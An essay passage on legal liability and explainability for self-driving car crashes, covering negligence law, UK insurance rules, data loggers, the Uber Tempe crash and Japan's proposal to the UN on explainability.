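Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) makes the legal case for that approach with *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case behind modern negligence law. A woman found a decomposing snail in her bottle of ginger beer. The article explains that the manufacturer was negligent because its bottling process was unsafe, not because it should have predicted what the snail would do. By the same logic, a court doesn't need to understand each decision of a neural network to judge whether a carmaker's testing, audits and monitoring were good enough. The article still suggests that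 explainable AI may help provide some answers.

A great advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on the company's own account, and a test result or time stamp is harder to misrepresent than a reason. It may also settle who is liable, which may be what matters most to an injured person. Chen and Hynd write that if the recorder shows the automated system was in control, the manufacturer (or in Britain the authorised company) would be liable, not the person on board.

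But a time stamp doesn't settle every dispute. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The sensor maker and the software maker may disagree about which component failed. *Explanations for Lawyers* notes that much of a system's decision-making can be hidden from the people who litigate over it, and sets out to identify which explanations they need. With no human driver, the system "could be the only witness" of a collision, according to SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021).

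The stronger argument for requiring a system's reasons is that engineers need them to repair the right fault. If Uber had known only that its car hit a woman with a bicycle, it might have trained the software on more pictures of people with bicycles. The software might then have classified them better, but it would still have discarded an object's history whenever it changed the object's classification. It could have passed a test that repeated the Tempe crash while the fault remained for, say, a person pushing a shopping trolley.

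Japan has raised this point with the UN. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it proposes to explore explainability as a basis for finding the root causes of failures and correcting them, and to discuss whether to amend Regulation No. 185 or its guidance. If a new rule merely required an explanation after each crash, a company could comply by using a text generator that writes plausible sentences. If the rule required companies to keep the inputs, the software version and the outputs of each stage, passengers couldn't read these records, but an investigator could use them to check whether the company's explanation was true.
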